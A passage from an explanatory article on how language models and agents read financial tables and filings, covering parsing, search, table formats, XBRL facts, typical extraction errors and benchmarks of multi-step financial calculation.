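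Better parsing only partly solves the problem. For *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), the software company Databricks gave agents 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins and 133 questions. Leading models of early 2026 answered 34.1% correctly on average. When Databricks supplied pages converted by its own parser, scores rose by an average of 16.1% in relative terms, or roughly five or six percentage points from that baseline.

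Anyone working with US companies can avoid much of this trouble, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes filings as web pages whose code marks the rows and columns.

### Splitting the text and searching it

A single 10-K may fit into a model's context window, but a large collection of filings won't. Most systems therefore split the text into passages and search them. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Vector search turns the question and each passage into a vector, called a text embedding, and returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's.

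Splitting a document into passages can separate a figure from the heading that gives its unit. In the Gujarat accounts, the unit appears a median of 13 lines above the figure. Some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so an amount without its heading could be misread by a factor of 100. When Tamang and colleagues split the text every 2,000 characters, 18% of the passages with figures had no unit, and when they split it every 800 characters, 67% had none.

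They then wrote a splitter that copies the unit and year headings into each passage. With 2,000-character passages, this reduced the share without a unit to 0.3%, but 29% still had no year, and larger passages barely helped. Some tables run over many pages and give the year only once.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 51 questions about the accounts using different search methods.

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per question |
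|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 15.7% | $0.023 |
| Vector search, best settings found | 35.3% | about $0.032 |
| Agent that can repeat vector searches | 27.5% | $0.050 |
| Vector and keyword search combined | 29.4% | $0.022 |
| Keyword search | 51.0% | $0.020 |
| Agent that searches for words and reads any range of lines | 58.8% | $0.058 |

The reading agent can move up the page until it finds the heading. On questions about a single printed figure, it got 70.8% right, compared with 12.5% for vector search. On questions about where something was in the document, both got 50%.

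These results come from one document and one answering model, and the group wrote the questions for its own system. A first set of 25 questions showed no significant differences between methods. The group then added questions on poorly covered parts of the document, knowing that vector search was weak there. The gap between keyword search and the reading agent is too small to count as a real difference, and keyword search cost a third as much, so it's a sensible place to start.

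### What text embeddings make of numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng and colleagues tested whether text embeddings can tell a number that meets a condition from one that doesn't. A typical question was "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with the candidate answers "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The embedding model turned all three sentences into vectors. For a question vector q and an answer vector a, the similarity is

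cos(q, a) = (q · a) ÷ (|q| × |a|)

where q · a multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products, and |q| is the length of q. The model passed if the 20% sentence scored higher than the 5% sentence.

The group built 1,000 such questions and rewrote the numbers in 17 other formats. Thirteen models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Models adapted from large language models averaged 56%, and older, smaller ones averaged 51%. Accuracy clearly varied with the number format.

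| Format | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% |
| Four digits with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5% |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% |
| One digit, divided by 10 | 0.8 | 61.6% |
| One digit, divided by 100 | 0.08 | 58.3% |
| Percent sign | 8% | 59.7% |

Accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose, and it was already at chance for four-digit numbers with a comma. Nearly all the figures in Apple's income statement are longer, with five or six digits and a comma.

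On the original whole numbers, the models averaged about 59% on questions with "above" and 44% on questions with "below". A score under 50% means a model usually preferred the wrong answer. Eleven of the 13 models did better on "above", which suggests that they tended to place the larger number nearer to the question whatever the condition was. If so, part of their success on "above" questions comes from this habit rather than from comparing the numbers.

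Training on financial text didn't help. Fin-E5, a version of e5-mistral-7b-instruct tuned for finance, averaged 54.0% across all 18 formats, while the original model averaged 54.8%.

The group also trained probes to recover the numbers from the vectors, but those results are unusable. The group measured fit with adjusted R², which should never exceed 1, and reported values from 1.01 to 4.98. The formula breaks down when a vector has more dimensions than there are test sentences, and here even the shortest vectors had 384 dimensions, with only about 300 sentences held out.

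### Does a search step have to compare numbers?

The test is stricter than ordinary search because the two candidate answers, written by DeepSeek-V3.1, differ only in their number. A search system can return both sentences about Alice's stake and leave the language model to compare 20% with 15%. The embedding then only has to find sentences about share ownership, which is the kind of task it was made for. The test also covered only single sentences, not the long passages that financial search systems store.

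The weakness matters when the right passage competes with hundreds of similar ones. A system that retrieves only eight of hundreds of passages about shareholdings may miss the one with the 20% stake. Financial tables cause the same problem, because the research lines for 2024 and 2025 differ in little but their numbers. Deng and colleagues found that sentences had almost identical vectors when they differed only in neighbouring numbers. The poor result of vector search on the Gujarat accounts fits this finding, although the missing headings also contributed.

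Embeddings hold some usable information about numbers. In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) turned descriptions of French motorists into vectors and trained a standard pricing model on them. This model predicted claims better than the usual model when data were scarce, but results on larger samples were mixed. The descriptions also included regions and car brands, so the gain may not come from the numbers. As with the probes on word vectors, a trained model can extract information that a plain similarity score misses.

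*NumColBERT* (2026) tries to close the gap by training the search model on numerical conditions while leaving the rest of the search system unchanged. For a condition such as "over 15%", storing the values in a database and filtering them there is usually simpler. A system can also narrow the search by company, form and fiscal year before it compares any vectors.

### CSV, Markdown, HTML, JSON or an image

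Once the system has found the table, it has to present it to the model. Here is Apple's research line in four common formats:

```
CSV       Research and development,"29,915","31,370","34,550"
Markdown  | Research and development | 29,915 | 31,370 | 34,550 |
HTML      <tr><th>Research and development</th><td>29,915</td>
          <td>31,370</td><td>34,550</td></tr>
JSON      {"line": "Research and development",
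           "2023": "29,915", "2024": "31,370", "2025": "34,550"}
```

CSV separates columns with commas, so a numeral that contains a comma needs quotation marks. Without them, the three figures turn into six.

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions about 1,089 artificial tables in several formats.

| Format | Exact answers | Tokens per table |
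|---|---|---|
| CSV | 80.8% | 149 |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 217 |
| HTML | 81.2% | 392 |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 227 |

LaTeX, a typesetting language, did worse partly because it led to more unusable replies. The other formats did about equally well, so CSV is attractive for simple tables because it uses few tokens. But Kim and colleagues kept only the questions that two small models had also answered correctly, which removed hard questions, where format may matter more.

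Other tests do show a difference. In *TableEval* (2025), three models scored about two points higher with HTML or LaTeX than with Markdown, and HTML roughly doubled their success at detecting merged cells. In *TeleTables* (2026), which used tables from telecommunications documents, HTML was best for most models, but Markdown remained competitive with 42% fewer tokens. A screenshot is a poor choice when text is available, since in the same tests Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images. That model is old, though, and current ones read images much better.

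JSON repeats the year beside every figure, so a model doesn't have to count columns to find 2025. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that this helped models look up values but hurt calculations that go through several rows in order, because the repeated labels make each row longer. A system can avoid this problem by using JSON to look up figures and code to do the calculations.

### How a model ends up in the wrong cell

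Accuracy in the tests by Kim and colleagues fell when tables had merged cells, and fell again when headings had several levels. Apple's third-quarter report has both. One heading, "Three months ended", covers two columns, and another, "Nine months ended", covers the next two. In CSV the top of the table looks like this:

```
,Three months ended,,Nine months ended,
,"June 28, 2025","June 29, 2024","June 28, 2025","June 29, 2024"
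```

The same two dates appear twice, once under the three-month heading and once under the nine-month heading. A model that looks for "June 28, 2025" can therefore return the nine-month figure as the quarter's, with the right label, year and units. HTML can state that a heading covers two columns, but it is safer to write the full heading over every column, as in "Three months ended June 28, 2025".

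Blank cells cause a similar error. If Apple had left the nonoperating line empty for 2024 and the converter had dropped the blank, (321) would have moved one column left and appeared as the 2024 figure.

In a long table, the headings may be hundreds of tokens away from a row, or missing if the system has cut the table to fit. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) lists such truncation as a common problem and reports that removing the marks between parts of the input, or changing their order, can lower performance by up to 20%. Repeating the headings every few dozen rows uses some extra tokens but keeps each figure near its year.

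### Reading XBRL facts instead of text

For many figures, a system can skip all of these steps and read the XBRL tags instead. According to *FinTagging* (2025), 65 countries have adopted XBRL. A tagged number is called a fact.

*Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) reproduces a tagged figure from Apple's 10-K for fiscal 2021. The page shows 880, and the underlying data includes the tag ProceedsFromIssuanceOfCommonStock, the period from 29 September 2019 to 26 September 2020, the unit (US dollars) and a code for rounding to the nearest million. A program that reads the tag and period can't take a figure from the neighbouring column by accident.

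Tagged facts are the better source for standard lines such as revenue, research expense or net income, especially across many companies. A test by Daloopa, which sells financial data, is consistent with this. ChatGPT with web search answered 64.2% of the single-number questions exactly, while Claude connected to Daloopa's database answered 91.6%. However, Daloopa has an interest in the result, and the two setups differed in model as well as data source.

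Figures without a standard tag still have to be extracted from the text. Financial Datasets' *We tested 6 LLMs on SEC filing extraction* gives annual recurring revenue and same-store sales as examples. Each company reports such measures in its own way, in press releases and earnings calls.

XBRL has faults of its own:

- **Similar and custom tags.** Several tags can fit the same line, and companies can create their own, so a search for one tag may miss a company that uses another. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *XBRLTagRec*, found that earlier models trained to assign tags struggled to tell the closest ones apart.
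- **Breakdowns under the same tag.** Tesla's automotive leasing revenue for 2020, $1,052 million, has a general revenue tag, and only an extra field names the product. A program that ignores the field could report it as Tesla's total revenue.
- **Scale and sign.** The file behind the page stores the digits as printed, with a separate scale code. A program that ignores the code reads $880 million as $880. Signs depend on the tag's definition, so a payment that the page shows in parentheses can be a positive fact.
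- **Filer mistakes.** Martin found that Palantir had attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines. In 2,826 annual reports from 200 companies, 87.7% of the declared totals added up exactly. The share was 98.7% where every part had a number, after allowing for rounding and breakdowns. The SEC's system accepts filings whose totals don't add up.

Even correct figures can mislead when they come from different filings. Apple's report for fiscal 2021 lists $880 million from issuing stock in 2020 and "other" financing of −$126 million. The next year's report has no separate line for issuing stock and gives "other" for 2020 as $754 million, which is 880 − 126. A program that takes each year's figure from the latest filing that shows it would get −$105 million for 2019 and $754 million for 2020, an increase of $859 million. On the old definition, "other" fell by $21 million.

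### Typical extraction errors

Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* sorts wrong answers in a useful way. Mantle, a software vendor, generates artificial investment documents with a known answer for every field. The benchmark counts missing, wrong and invented values separately, and has classes for errors of scale, rounding and sign and for dates up to three days off. The table applies similar classes to Apple's 2025 figures, in millions of dollars.

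| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Revenue stored as $416,161, net income as $112,010,000,000 | Net margin of about 27 million percent |
| Sign | (321) stored as 321 | Pre-tax income is off by exactly twice the item |
| Period | Research expense of 31,370 | Operating expenses fall 3,180 short, the difference between the two years |
| Rounding | Research expense of 34,600 | Totals miss by a small, round amount |
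| Missing row | No selling, general and administrative expense | Total is off by 27,601, the value of the missing row |
| Wrong row | Operating income given as pre-tax income | Off by 321, the line between them |
| Near date | Year end of 30 September instead of 27 September | Doesn't match the column heading |

These checks can miss scale and period errors that affect every figure. If all the figures are too small by a factor of a million, every margin is still right, and the error shows up only when the figures are compared with a per-share amount or another company's accounts. If the model copies the whole 2024 column as 2025, every total still adds up.

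Mantle's rounding class covers any number that is outside the tolerance but within 5% of the correct one. Under this rule, giving operating income instead of pre-tax income counts as a rounding error because the two are so close. Giving Apple's research expense for 2023 instead of 2024 also counts, because the 2023 figure is 4.6% lower. Anyone who uses such classes should check a sample of the "rounding" errors by hand before concluding that they are harmless.

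Missing values can be the largest problem with smaller models. Taktile (2026), another vendor, tested extraction from financial statements and found that 59.5% of outputs from Claude Haiku and 38.1% from the larger Claude Sonnet lacked required fields. Among complete outputs, 84.3% of Haiku's values and 88.2% of Sonnet's matched. The incomplete outputs came mostly from the hardest documents, so these match rates overstate both models' accuracy. Models also omit rows when they fill in whole workbooks.

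### A checklist for Apple's table

1. **Confirm the document.** It should be Apple's own 10-K for fiscal 2025 and the company-wide income statement, not a table for one region or product.
2. **Read the heading first.** It gives separate scales for dollars, shares and per-share amounts.
3. **Match every column to its dates.** Apple prints the latest year first, while the compact version in the first section starts with 2023. A prompt that asks for "the first column" gets a different year from each.
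4. **Copy whole rows, including blanks.** Store (321) as −321.
5. **Keep the printed numeral beside the converted value.** For research, that is "34,550" and 34,550,000,000 US dollars, with the page and row.
6. **Run the sums.** For 2025, 416,161 − 220,960 = 195,201 and 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. Then 195,201 − 62,151 = 133,050, 133,050 − 321 = 132,729 and 132,729 − 20,719 = 112,010. The same five sums hold for 2023 and 2024.
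7. **Compare the older columns with last year's 10-K.** A difference means that Apple has revised or moved something, or that the model has misread one of the filings.
8. **Look up the XBRL fact for any figure that matters.** If it disagrees with the page, a person should read both.

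## Testing multi-step calculation over financial tables

Most questions about accounts take several steps, and a mistake in one of them usually spoils the answer. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much of the rise in Apple's operating income between 2024 and 2025 came from a higher profit margin rather than from higher sales. The answer takes ten steps:

| Steps | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
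| 1–4 | Look up revenue and operating income for both years | 391,035 and 123,216 for 2024; 416,161 and 133,050 for 2025 |
| 5–6 | Divide income by revenue in each year | 31.51% and 31.97% |
| 7 | Subtract the margins | 0.46 percentage points |
| 8 | Multiply by 2025 revenue | 1,917 |
| 9 | Subtract the operating incomes | 9,834 |
| 10 | Divide 1,917 by 9,834 | 19.5% |

If a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 97% of the time, and errors in different steps are independent, it gets all ten right 0.97^10 ≈ 74% of the time. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

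Real errors are not independent. A model that reads the 2023 column instead of the 2024 one gets 47.7% instead of 19.5%, and that one mistake makes seven of its ten results wrong. If the ten steps are right 97% of the time on average, the chance that all ten are right can be anything from 70%, when no question contains two errors, to 97%, when all the errors fall on the same questions. Some errors also cancel, as when a wrong scale drops out of both margins. A model's accuracy on short questions therefore doesn't determine its accuracy on long ones, so a test has to include long questions.

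### The first test sets and their wrong answers

FinQA and TAT-QA, both from 2021, were the standard tests for years. FinQA has 8,281 questions about company earnings reports, and each answer comes with a short program that calculates it. In both tests, the model received a short extract containing the figures it needed. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average extract was about 1,000 tokens in FinQA and 590 in TAT-QA, so the model had little searching left to do.

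People wrote these questions and answers, and some contained mistakes. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, rechecked four finance test sets, including one built on FinQA and one on TAT-QA. In the FinQA set they corrected 55 of 795 answers (6.9%) and reworded another 58 questions. In the TAT-QA set they corrected 19 of 288 answers and reworded 9 questions. One typical problem was a question about "the range" of some values, which could mean either the interval from 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

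DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 60.9% on the original FinQA set and 87.4% on the corrected one. The corrections affected 14% of the questions, so they explain at most 14 points of the 26.5-point gain. The rest probably came from clearer rules about units, percentages and decimal places. Wrong answer keys also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 7% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that scores above 93% must be reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it saw them in training.

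Tang and colleagues combined the corrected questions with 908 new ones, for 2,238 in total. GPT-4o drafted the new questions from a library of financial formulas, and experts corrected them. The group rated each question's difficulty from the program that solves it:

difficulty = ln(operators) + ln(lines + pairs of parentheses)

A three-line program with two operators and no parentheses scores ln 2 + ln 3 = 1.79, close to the average for the easy questions. The 238 hard questions average 4.88, with about ten operators each.

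One question describes a hedge fund that starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%, which brings it to $162 million. The manager takes 2% of that, or $3.24 million, leaving $158.76 million. The manager also takes 20% of any gain beyond the first 5%, which means 20% of the amount above $126 million. That amount is $32.76 million, so the second fee is $6.55 million. The investors' net return is 162 − 3.24 − 6.55 − 120 = $32.21 million. A model that leaves out the 5% threshold gets $31.01 million, which looks just as plausible. The test catches this error because it accepts only answers within 0.2% of the correct value.

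On the hard questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 81.1% with written reasoning and 89.1% when it wrote a program. GPT-4o improved more with programs, from 65.6% to 83.6%. All the models in this test date from early 2025 or before.

### Hiding numbers and generating tables

Two newer tests don't need people to write the answers. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removes figures from the annual reports of 453 S&P 500 companies and has models restore them using the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. For example, a model might have to fill the gap in "operating income rose by ___ in 2025". Its answer is checked against the company's own figure.

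Many hidden figures can't be worked out from the tables, so the group had three leading models judge each one and kept the 2,406 that all three considered answerable. In a trial, financial experts agreed with 276 of 287 such verdicts. However, this filter removes questions that confuse the leading models, and those same models were then tested on the questions that remained.

The marking rule is loose because it rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one. It correctly matches "$391 billion" to 391,035 million, but it would also match "$400 billion" to Apple's revenue for both 2024 and 2025, since both round to $400 billion at one significant figure.

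*V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate both the tables and the questions. The program invents companies with consistent accounts, then builds each question as a tree. The leaves are table cells, and every other node is an operation such as subtraction or growth. The program evaluates the tree to get the answer and uses templates to turn the tree into English. Operating income, for example, is a tree with two levels. The first subtracts the cost of goods from revenue, and the second subtracts operating expenses from the result. A question's difficulty depends on the number of levels, which the program sets.

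Generated questions take almost no effort to produce, and a model can't have memorised the answers. Their weakness is the wording. The group concedes that some of the English is ambiguous, and a tree with eight levels produces a sentence that no analyst would write.

### Does accuracy fall as steps are added?

Zhang and colleagues reported that even the best models of 2025 failed 10% to 20% of multi-step calculations. That range is based on ten questions, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro missed one and Claude Sonnet 4 missed two. The table gives the full results for both models, and its two right-hand columns come from the smaller set that experts had labelled.

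| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini, expert set | Claude, expert set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one figure | 91.8% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Compare one measure across periods | 94.0% | 82.6% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Combine two measures | 96.3% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| Combine three or more, or several steps | 90.0% (10 questions) | 80.0% (10) | 75.0% (8) | 37.5% (8) |

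Gemini answered 15 of the 18 multi-step questions correctly and Claude 11. These results are worse than the reported range, but 18 questions are too few for a firm estimate. The other rows show no steady decline, and Gemini did better at combining two measures than at looking up one. The main set may also understate the difficulty, because the group took each question's type from the models that answered it correctly. Questions that no model solved therefore have no type, and the four types add up to 20 fewer questions than the full set.

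In one multi-step question, Gemini reached the correct answer only because of a rounding error. The hidden figure was the price a property fund paid for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The table gave the fund's 18.1% share of the centre's mortgage as $7.2 million. Gemini divided 7.2 by 0.181 to get the whole mortgage, subtracted it from the purchase price and took 90% of the rest. It correctly answered $20.2 million, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million. But Gemini had truncated the mortgage from $39.78 million to $39.7 million. At full precision its method gives $20.1 million, which the marking rule would have rejected.

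Larsen and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of steps, using only open models and 100 questions for each result below. One set of tables had a regular layout. The other imitated quarterly filings, and for these tables the program could build trees of only four levels.

| Model and tables | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | 7 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
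| Gemma-31B, regular tables | 84.0% | 95.3% | 90.7% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 85.0% | 72.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, regular tables | 77.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 53.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-31B, 10-Q tables | 100% | 98.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10-Q tables | 98.0% | 95.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | – | – | – | – |

A constant error rate per step doesn't explain these results. On regular tables, neither model did worse at four steps than at one, but the accuracy of both dropped sharply after six. Gemma's 85% at six steps is equivalent to 97.3% per step, which predicts 80% at eight steps, but Gemma scored 55%. Long questions may be harder to read as well as to calculate, because each extra level adds another nested phrase.

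The scores also don't fit together. Gemma scored 97.6% on regular tables when the questions were a mixture of zero to five steps. Its scores on regular tables for one to five steps are no higher than 95.3%, so about half of the mixture would have to be plain lookups, all answered correctly. The group also calls the 10-Q tables synthetic in one place and real in another. The general finding that models do worse on long chains of steps is more believable than any single figure.

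Breaking a long question into smaller ones helped the weaker models. When Larsen and colleagues asked each step as a separate question in a conversation, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 55.2% to 86.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.8% to 86.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

The researchers also deliberately damaged the tables. Swapping digits for similar characters, such as the letter O for a zero, lowered Gemma's score on 10-Q tables from 98.4% to 82%. Changing the units lowered it to 3%. They conclude that models mostly ignore unit labels, but the evidence is doubtful because they designed the changes to leave the correct answer the same, and a new unit normally changes it. If they graded against the original answers, a model that read the new label correctly would have been marked wrong.

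### Whole statements, with and without the formula

In their FinIndices test, Tong and colleagues gave models the full financial statements of Chinese listed companies instead of extracts. Inputs average 16,000 tokens and reach about 32,000. The answer to each question is either a single figure or a table, which has eight figures on average. A table is marked wrong if any figure in it is wrong.

The questions depend heavily on which period each figure covers. Chinese companies, like American ones, report cash flow as a running total for the year, so fourth-quarter cash flow is the annual figure minus the nine-month figure. The group sometimes left out the nine-month report, and the correct answer was then that there was not enough information. A model that just compares the two annual columns gives a confident wrong answer.

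A program calculated the answers from textbook formulas, and three expert accountants checked the questions in the final test. All three agreed on 484 of the original 684 questions (71%), two agreed on another 171, and the remaining 29 had no majority.

| Model | One figure, formula given | One figure, no formula | Table, formulas given | Table, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
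| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.2% | 52.7% | 48.2% | 22.7% |

The Qwen models are Alibaba's own, so Qwen's lead on tables with formulas deserves some caution. Smaller models trained specifically for finance did far worse. The best of them, DianJin-R1-32B, got only 41.3% of single figures right even with the formula.

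Gemini got fewer than half as many tables wrong when it was given the formulas. Tong and colleagues conclude that models lack accounting knowledge, but some of the gap may come from questions with several acceptable answers. Their formulas for how long a company holds its stock use a 360-day year. An analyst who uses 365 days gets a figure 1.4% higher, which is scored as wrong. Without the formula, a model has to guess which convention the questioner uses. For everyday work, the remedy in either case is to put the formula in the prompt.

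The table scores also show that errors cluster strongly in the same tables. If Gemini had a 79.6% chance of getting each figure right, independently of the others, it would complete only 16% of tables with eight figures, but it completed 70.7%. The marking raised this score a little, because a table counts as correct if it contains every required number, even in the wrong cell.

Tong and colleagues argue that producing a table uses up a model's capacity to reason. In one table, a model had to compare a company's net assets at the end of a quarter with those a year earlier. It instead used the figure from the start of the year, which balance sheets print beside the current one, and reported a fall of 3.25% instead of 4.22%. A model had done the same calculation correctly when asked it as a single question, but for a different company, so the comparison doesn't prove that the table caused the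 error.

On about 6,000 table questions that no expert had checked, Gemini scored 34.5% with formulas, half its score on the checked ones. The checked questions may be easier or, more worryingly, many of the reference answers to the unchecked questions may be wrong.

### Which mistakes remain

Tang and colleagues classified 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, which had written a program for each one. Two studies from earlier sections also classified wrong answers, but from agents that had to find their own data.

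| First or main mistake | Tang and colleagues, figures supplied | Yang and colleagues, agent searches | Guan and colleagues, agent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong figures | 9% | 87.7% | 76.3% |
| Question misread | 25% | Not separate | Not separate |
| Wrong formula or definition | 26% | 8.6% | 16.8% |
| Calculation | 40% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

Tang and colleagues also count early rounding, wrong units, missing minus signs and percentages in the wrong format as calculation errors. For example, a program that returns 0.0643 instead of 6.43 has made a calculation error. This helps explain the 40% in the first column, even though a computer ran the programs. Formula errors rose from 5% of the mistakes on easy questions to 35% on hard ones.

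Most of the difference between the columns comes from the design of the tests. A model can't pick the wrong filing when the question already contains the figures. When an agent has to search, it usually makes a mistake before it gets to choosing a formula, so the study doesn't show whether it would have chosen the right formula.

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, give points for each step, so the scores also show how models do on the later steps. They work at Rogo, a company with its own financial research agent, and 52 finance professionals wrote the 928 questions. One question asks how much Udemy's annual recurring revenue from business customers would grow in a year if it kept 97% of its current revenue and won $25 million from new customers. The steps are 527.20 × 0.97 = 511.38, 511.38 + 25 = 536.38, and (536.38 − 527.20) ÷ 527.20 = 1.74%. The model has to find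 the 97%, which is the retention rate for large customers. If it picks another rate and does everything else correctly, it earns 6 points for its correct inputs and methods and loses 24.

The best of ten models earned 58.8% of the points, and none got more than 45% of the final answers right. Among attempts in which a model had every figure and definition right, calculation scores varied by about 5 points between models and by about 50 points between questions. So once a model had set up the problem, the choice of model mattered little, and some questions were hard for all of them. Wang and colleagues assigned criteria to stages by a rule based on their wording, so the division is rough. They also included only questions that Rogo's agent and at least one other leading system had failed, which makes the scores lower than they would be on ordinary work.

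These results suggest that calculation errors shrink first as models improve and get access to code. The main remaining problem is choosing the right formula, definition or period when the model is given the figures, and getting the right data when it has to search for them. This is an inference from tests with different designs, because no study has followed the same questions through several generations of models.

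A model can also make a mistake and still get the right answer. For example, a model asked whether Apple's operating margin rose in 2025 will correctly answer yes even if it compares 2025 with 2023 instead of 2024. To catch such mistakes, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinReasoning*, score the answer separately from the database fields and dates the model used. Their test has 4,800 questions on Chinese companies and markets, and also covers finding errors in financial text and writing analysis. They ran 19 models on it.

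### Scores in late 2026

The company Vals AI runs *Finance Agent*, a widely used test for agents that do the work of junior analysts. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 of the test with a score of 69.47%.

| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
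| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 min |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
| 18 | Muse Ember | 63.83% | $0.06 | 1 min 29 s |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

The models differ much less in accuracy than in price. Inkling 2 Small scored two points below the leader at about a twenty-seventh of the cost, so it could be the better choice for someone who checks every answer anyway.

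The June version of Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) uses three language models to mark answers against several weighted checks, and an answer that fails an essential check scores zero. The best model at the time scored 57.9% with partial credit. Counting only perfect answers lowered scores by 11 to 13 points, and no model reached 46%. The leading models scored above 70% on analysing earnings and on general calculations, but none scored above 23% on building financial models or on comparing past takeovers. Vals AI has since revised the test, so the rise in the best score from 57.9% to 69.5% is not a clean measure of progress.

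Some marks are debatable. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The agent correctly calculated the company-wide ratios for those years as 86.2% and 91.9%. It replied that both were above the legal threshold, but that some of Centene's local plans had paid rebates, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. It lost 40% of the marks because the expected answer was that Centene owed nothing. A reader who wanted to know about actual rebates would have preferred the agent's answer.

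Scores are lower when the answer is a complete list. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 70 requests about large spreadsheets, with up to an hour for each. Each request had about eleven criteria, and an attempt passed only if it met all of them. Some criteria required every item in a set, and others forbade extra items. The best setup, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median was 19.3%.

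One request was for a table of leases with a discount that would end or a break clause that could still take effect. Of the nine that qualified, the agent found the six with ending discounts but missed the three with break clauses, which were on another sheet, where a filter hid one of them. Every lease it listed was correct, so someone using the list for a rent forecast would have had no sign that a third of the leases were missing.

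These scores make agents look worse than they would on typical work, because the professionals who wrote the requests started from tasks that AI models had failed to do for them. The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the scores. An agent that met each of eleven criteria 92% of the time, independently, would pass only 40% of its attempts. A score of 38.3% is therefore compatible with answers that are mostly right, though a mostly right list of leases may still be useless. Only 6 of the 70 requests are about finance and investing, and a language model did the marking.

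Models seem to do no better on consumer questions. In September 2026 the company Saturn reported that models got 57% of its consumer finance questions wrong on average. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it benefits when general chatbots look unreliable.

### Building a small private test

Public scores are a weak guide to how a model will do on a particular firm's documents. A private test of 50 to 100 questions is a better guide and takes a few days to build. The questions should come from work people in the firm have done, on the documents they use, including badly scanned ones. A few questions should have no answer in the documents, as in Tong and colleagues' test.

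For Apple's income statement, a set of questions might look like this. The steps include looking up each figure.

| Question | Steps | Answer | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was operating income in fiscal 2025, in millions? | 1 | 133,050 | Exact |
| By how much did it rise from fiscal 2024? | 3 | 9,834 | Exact |
| What was the operating margin in fiscal 2025, to two decimals? | 3 | 31.97% | 31.96% to 31.98% |
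| By how many points did tax as a share of pre-tax income change from fiscal 2024? | 7 | Down 8.48 | 8.47 to 8.49, and "down" |
| What share of the rise in operating income came from the higher margin, valued at 2025 revenue? | 10 | 19.5% | 19.4% to 19.6% |
| What was operating income in the last quarter of fiscal 2025? | – | Not in the table | Any reply that says so |

Each question states the period, the unit, the rounding and, if a measure has more than one definition, which one to use. The fifth question needs the words "valued at 2025 revenue" because without them 18.3%, which uses 2024 revenue, would be an equally sensible answer. One person should work out the answers in a spreadsheet and another should repeat the work without seeing them. If their answers differ, the question probably needs rewriting. The formulas can then be reused with other companies' accounts to create more questions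 with little extra work.

**Tolerances** should be small enough to separate the right answer from the likely wrong ones. With a 1% tolerance, Apple's operating income for 2025 would pass as its pre-tax income, but a 0.2% tolerance rules it out. Figures copied straight from a table should match exactly unless the question allows rounding. Percentages are easier to mark with a fixed margin in percentage points, because a relative tolerance becomes far too strict when the correct answer is close to zero.

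Strict and partial scores measure different things, so it is worth recording both. The strict score is the share of questions with a fully correct answer, and it estimates how often someone could use the output unchanged. For the partial score, the model has to list its inputs and intermediate results. In the ten-step question, the model that read the 2023 column scores 3 out of 10 if every wrong result loses a point. It scores 8 if later steps get credit for being consistent with earlier ones, because only the two lookups were mistakes. The final answer is wrong under both methods, but the second is better for finding out what to fix.

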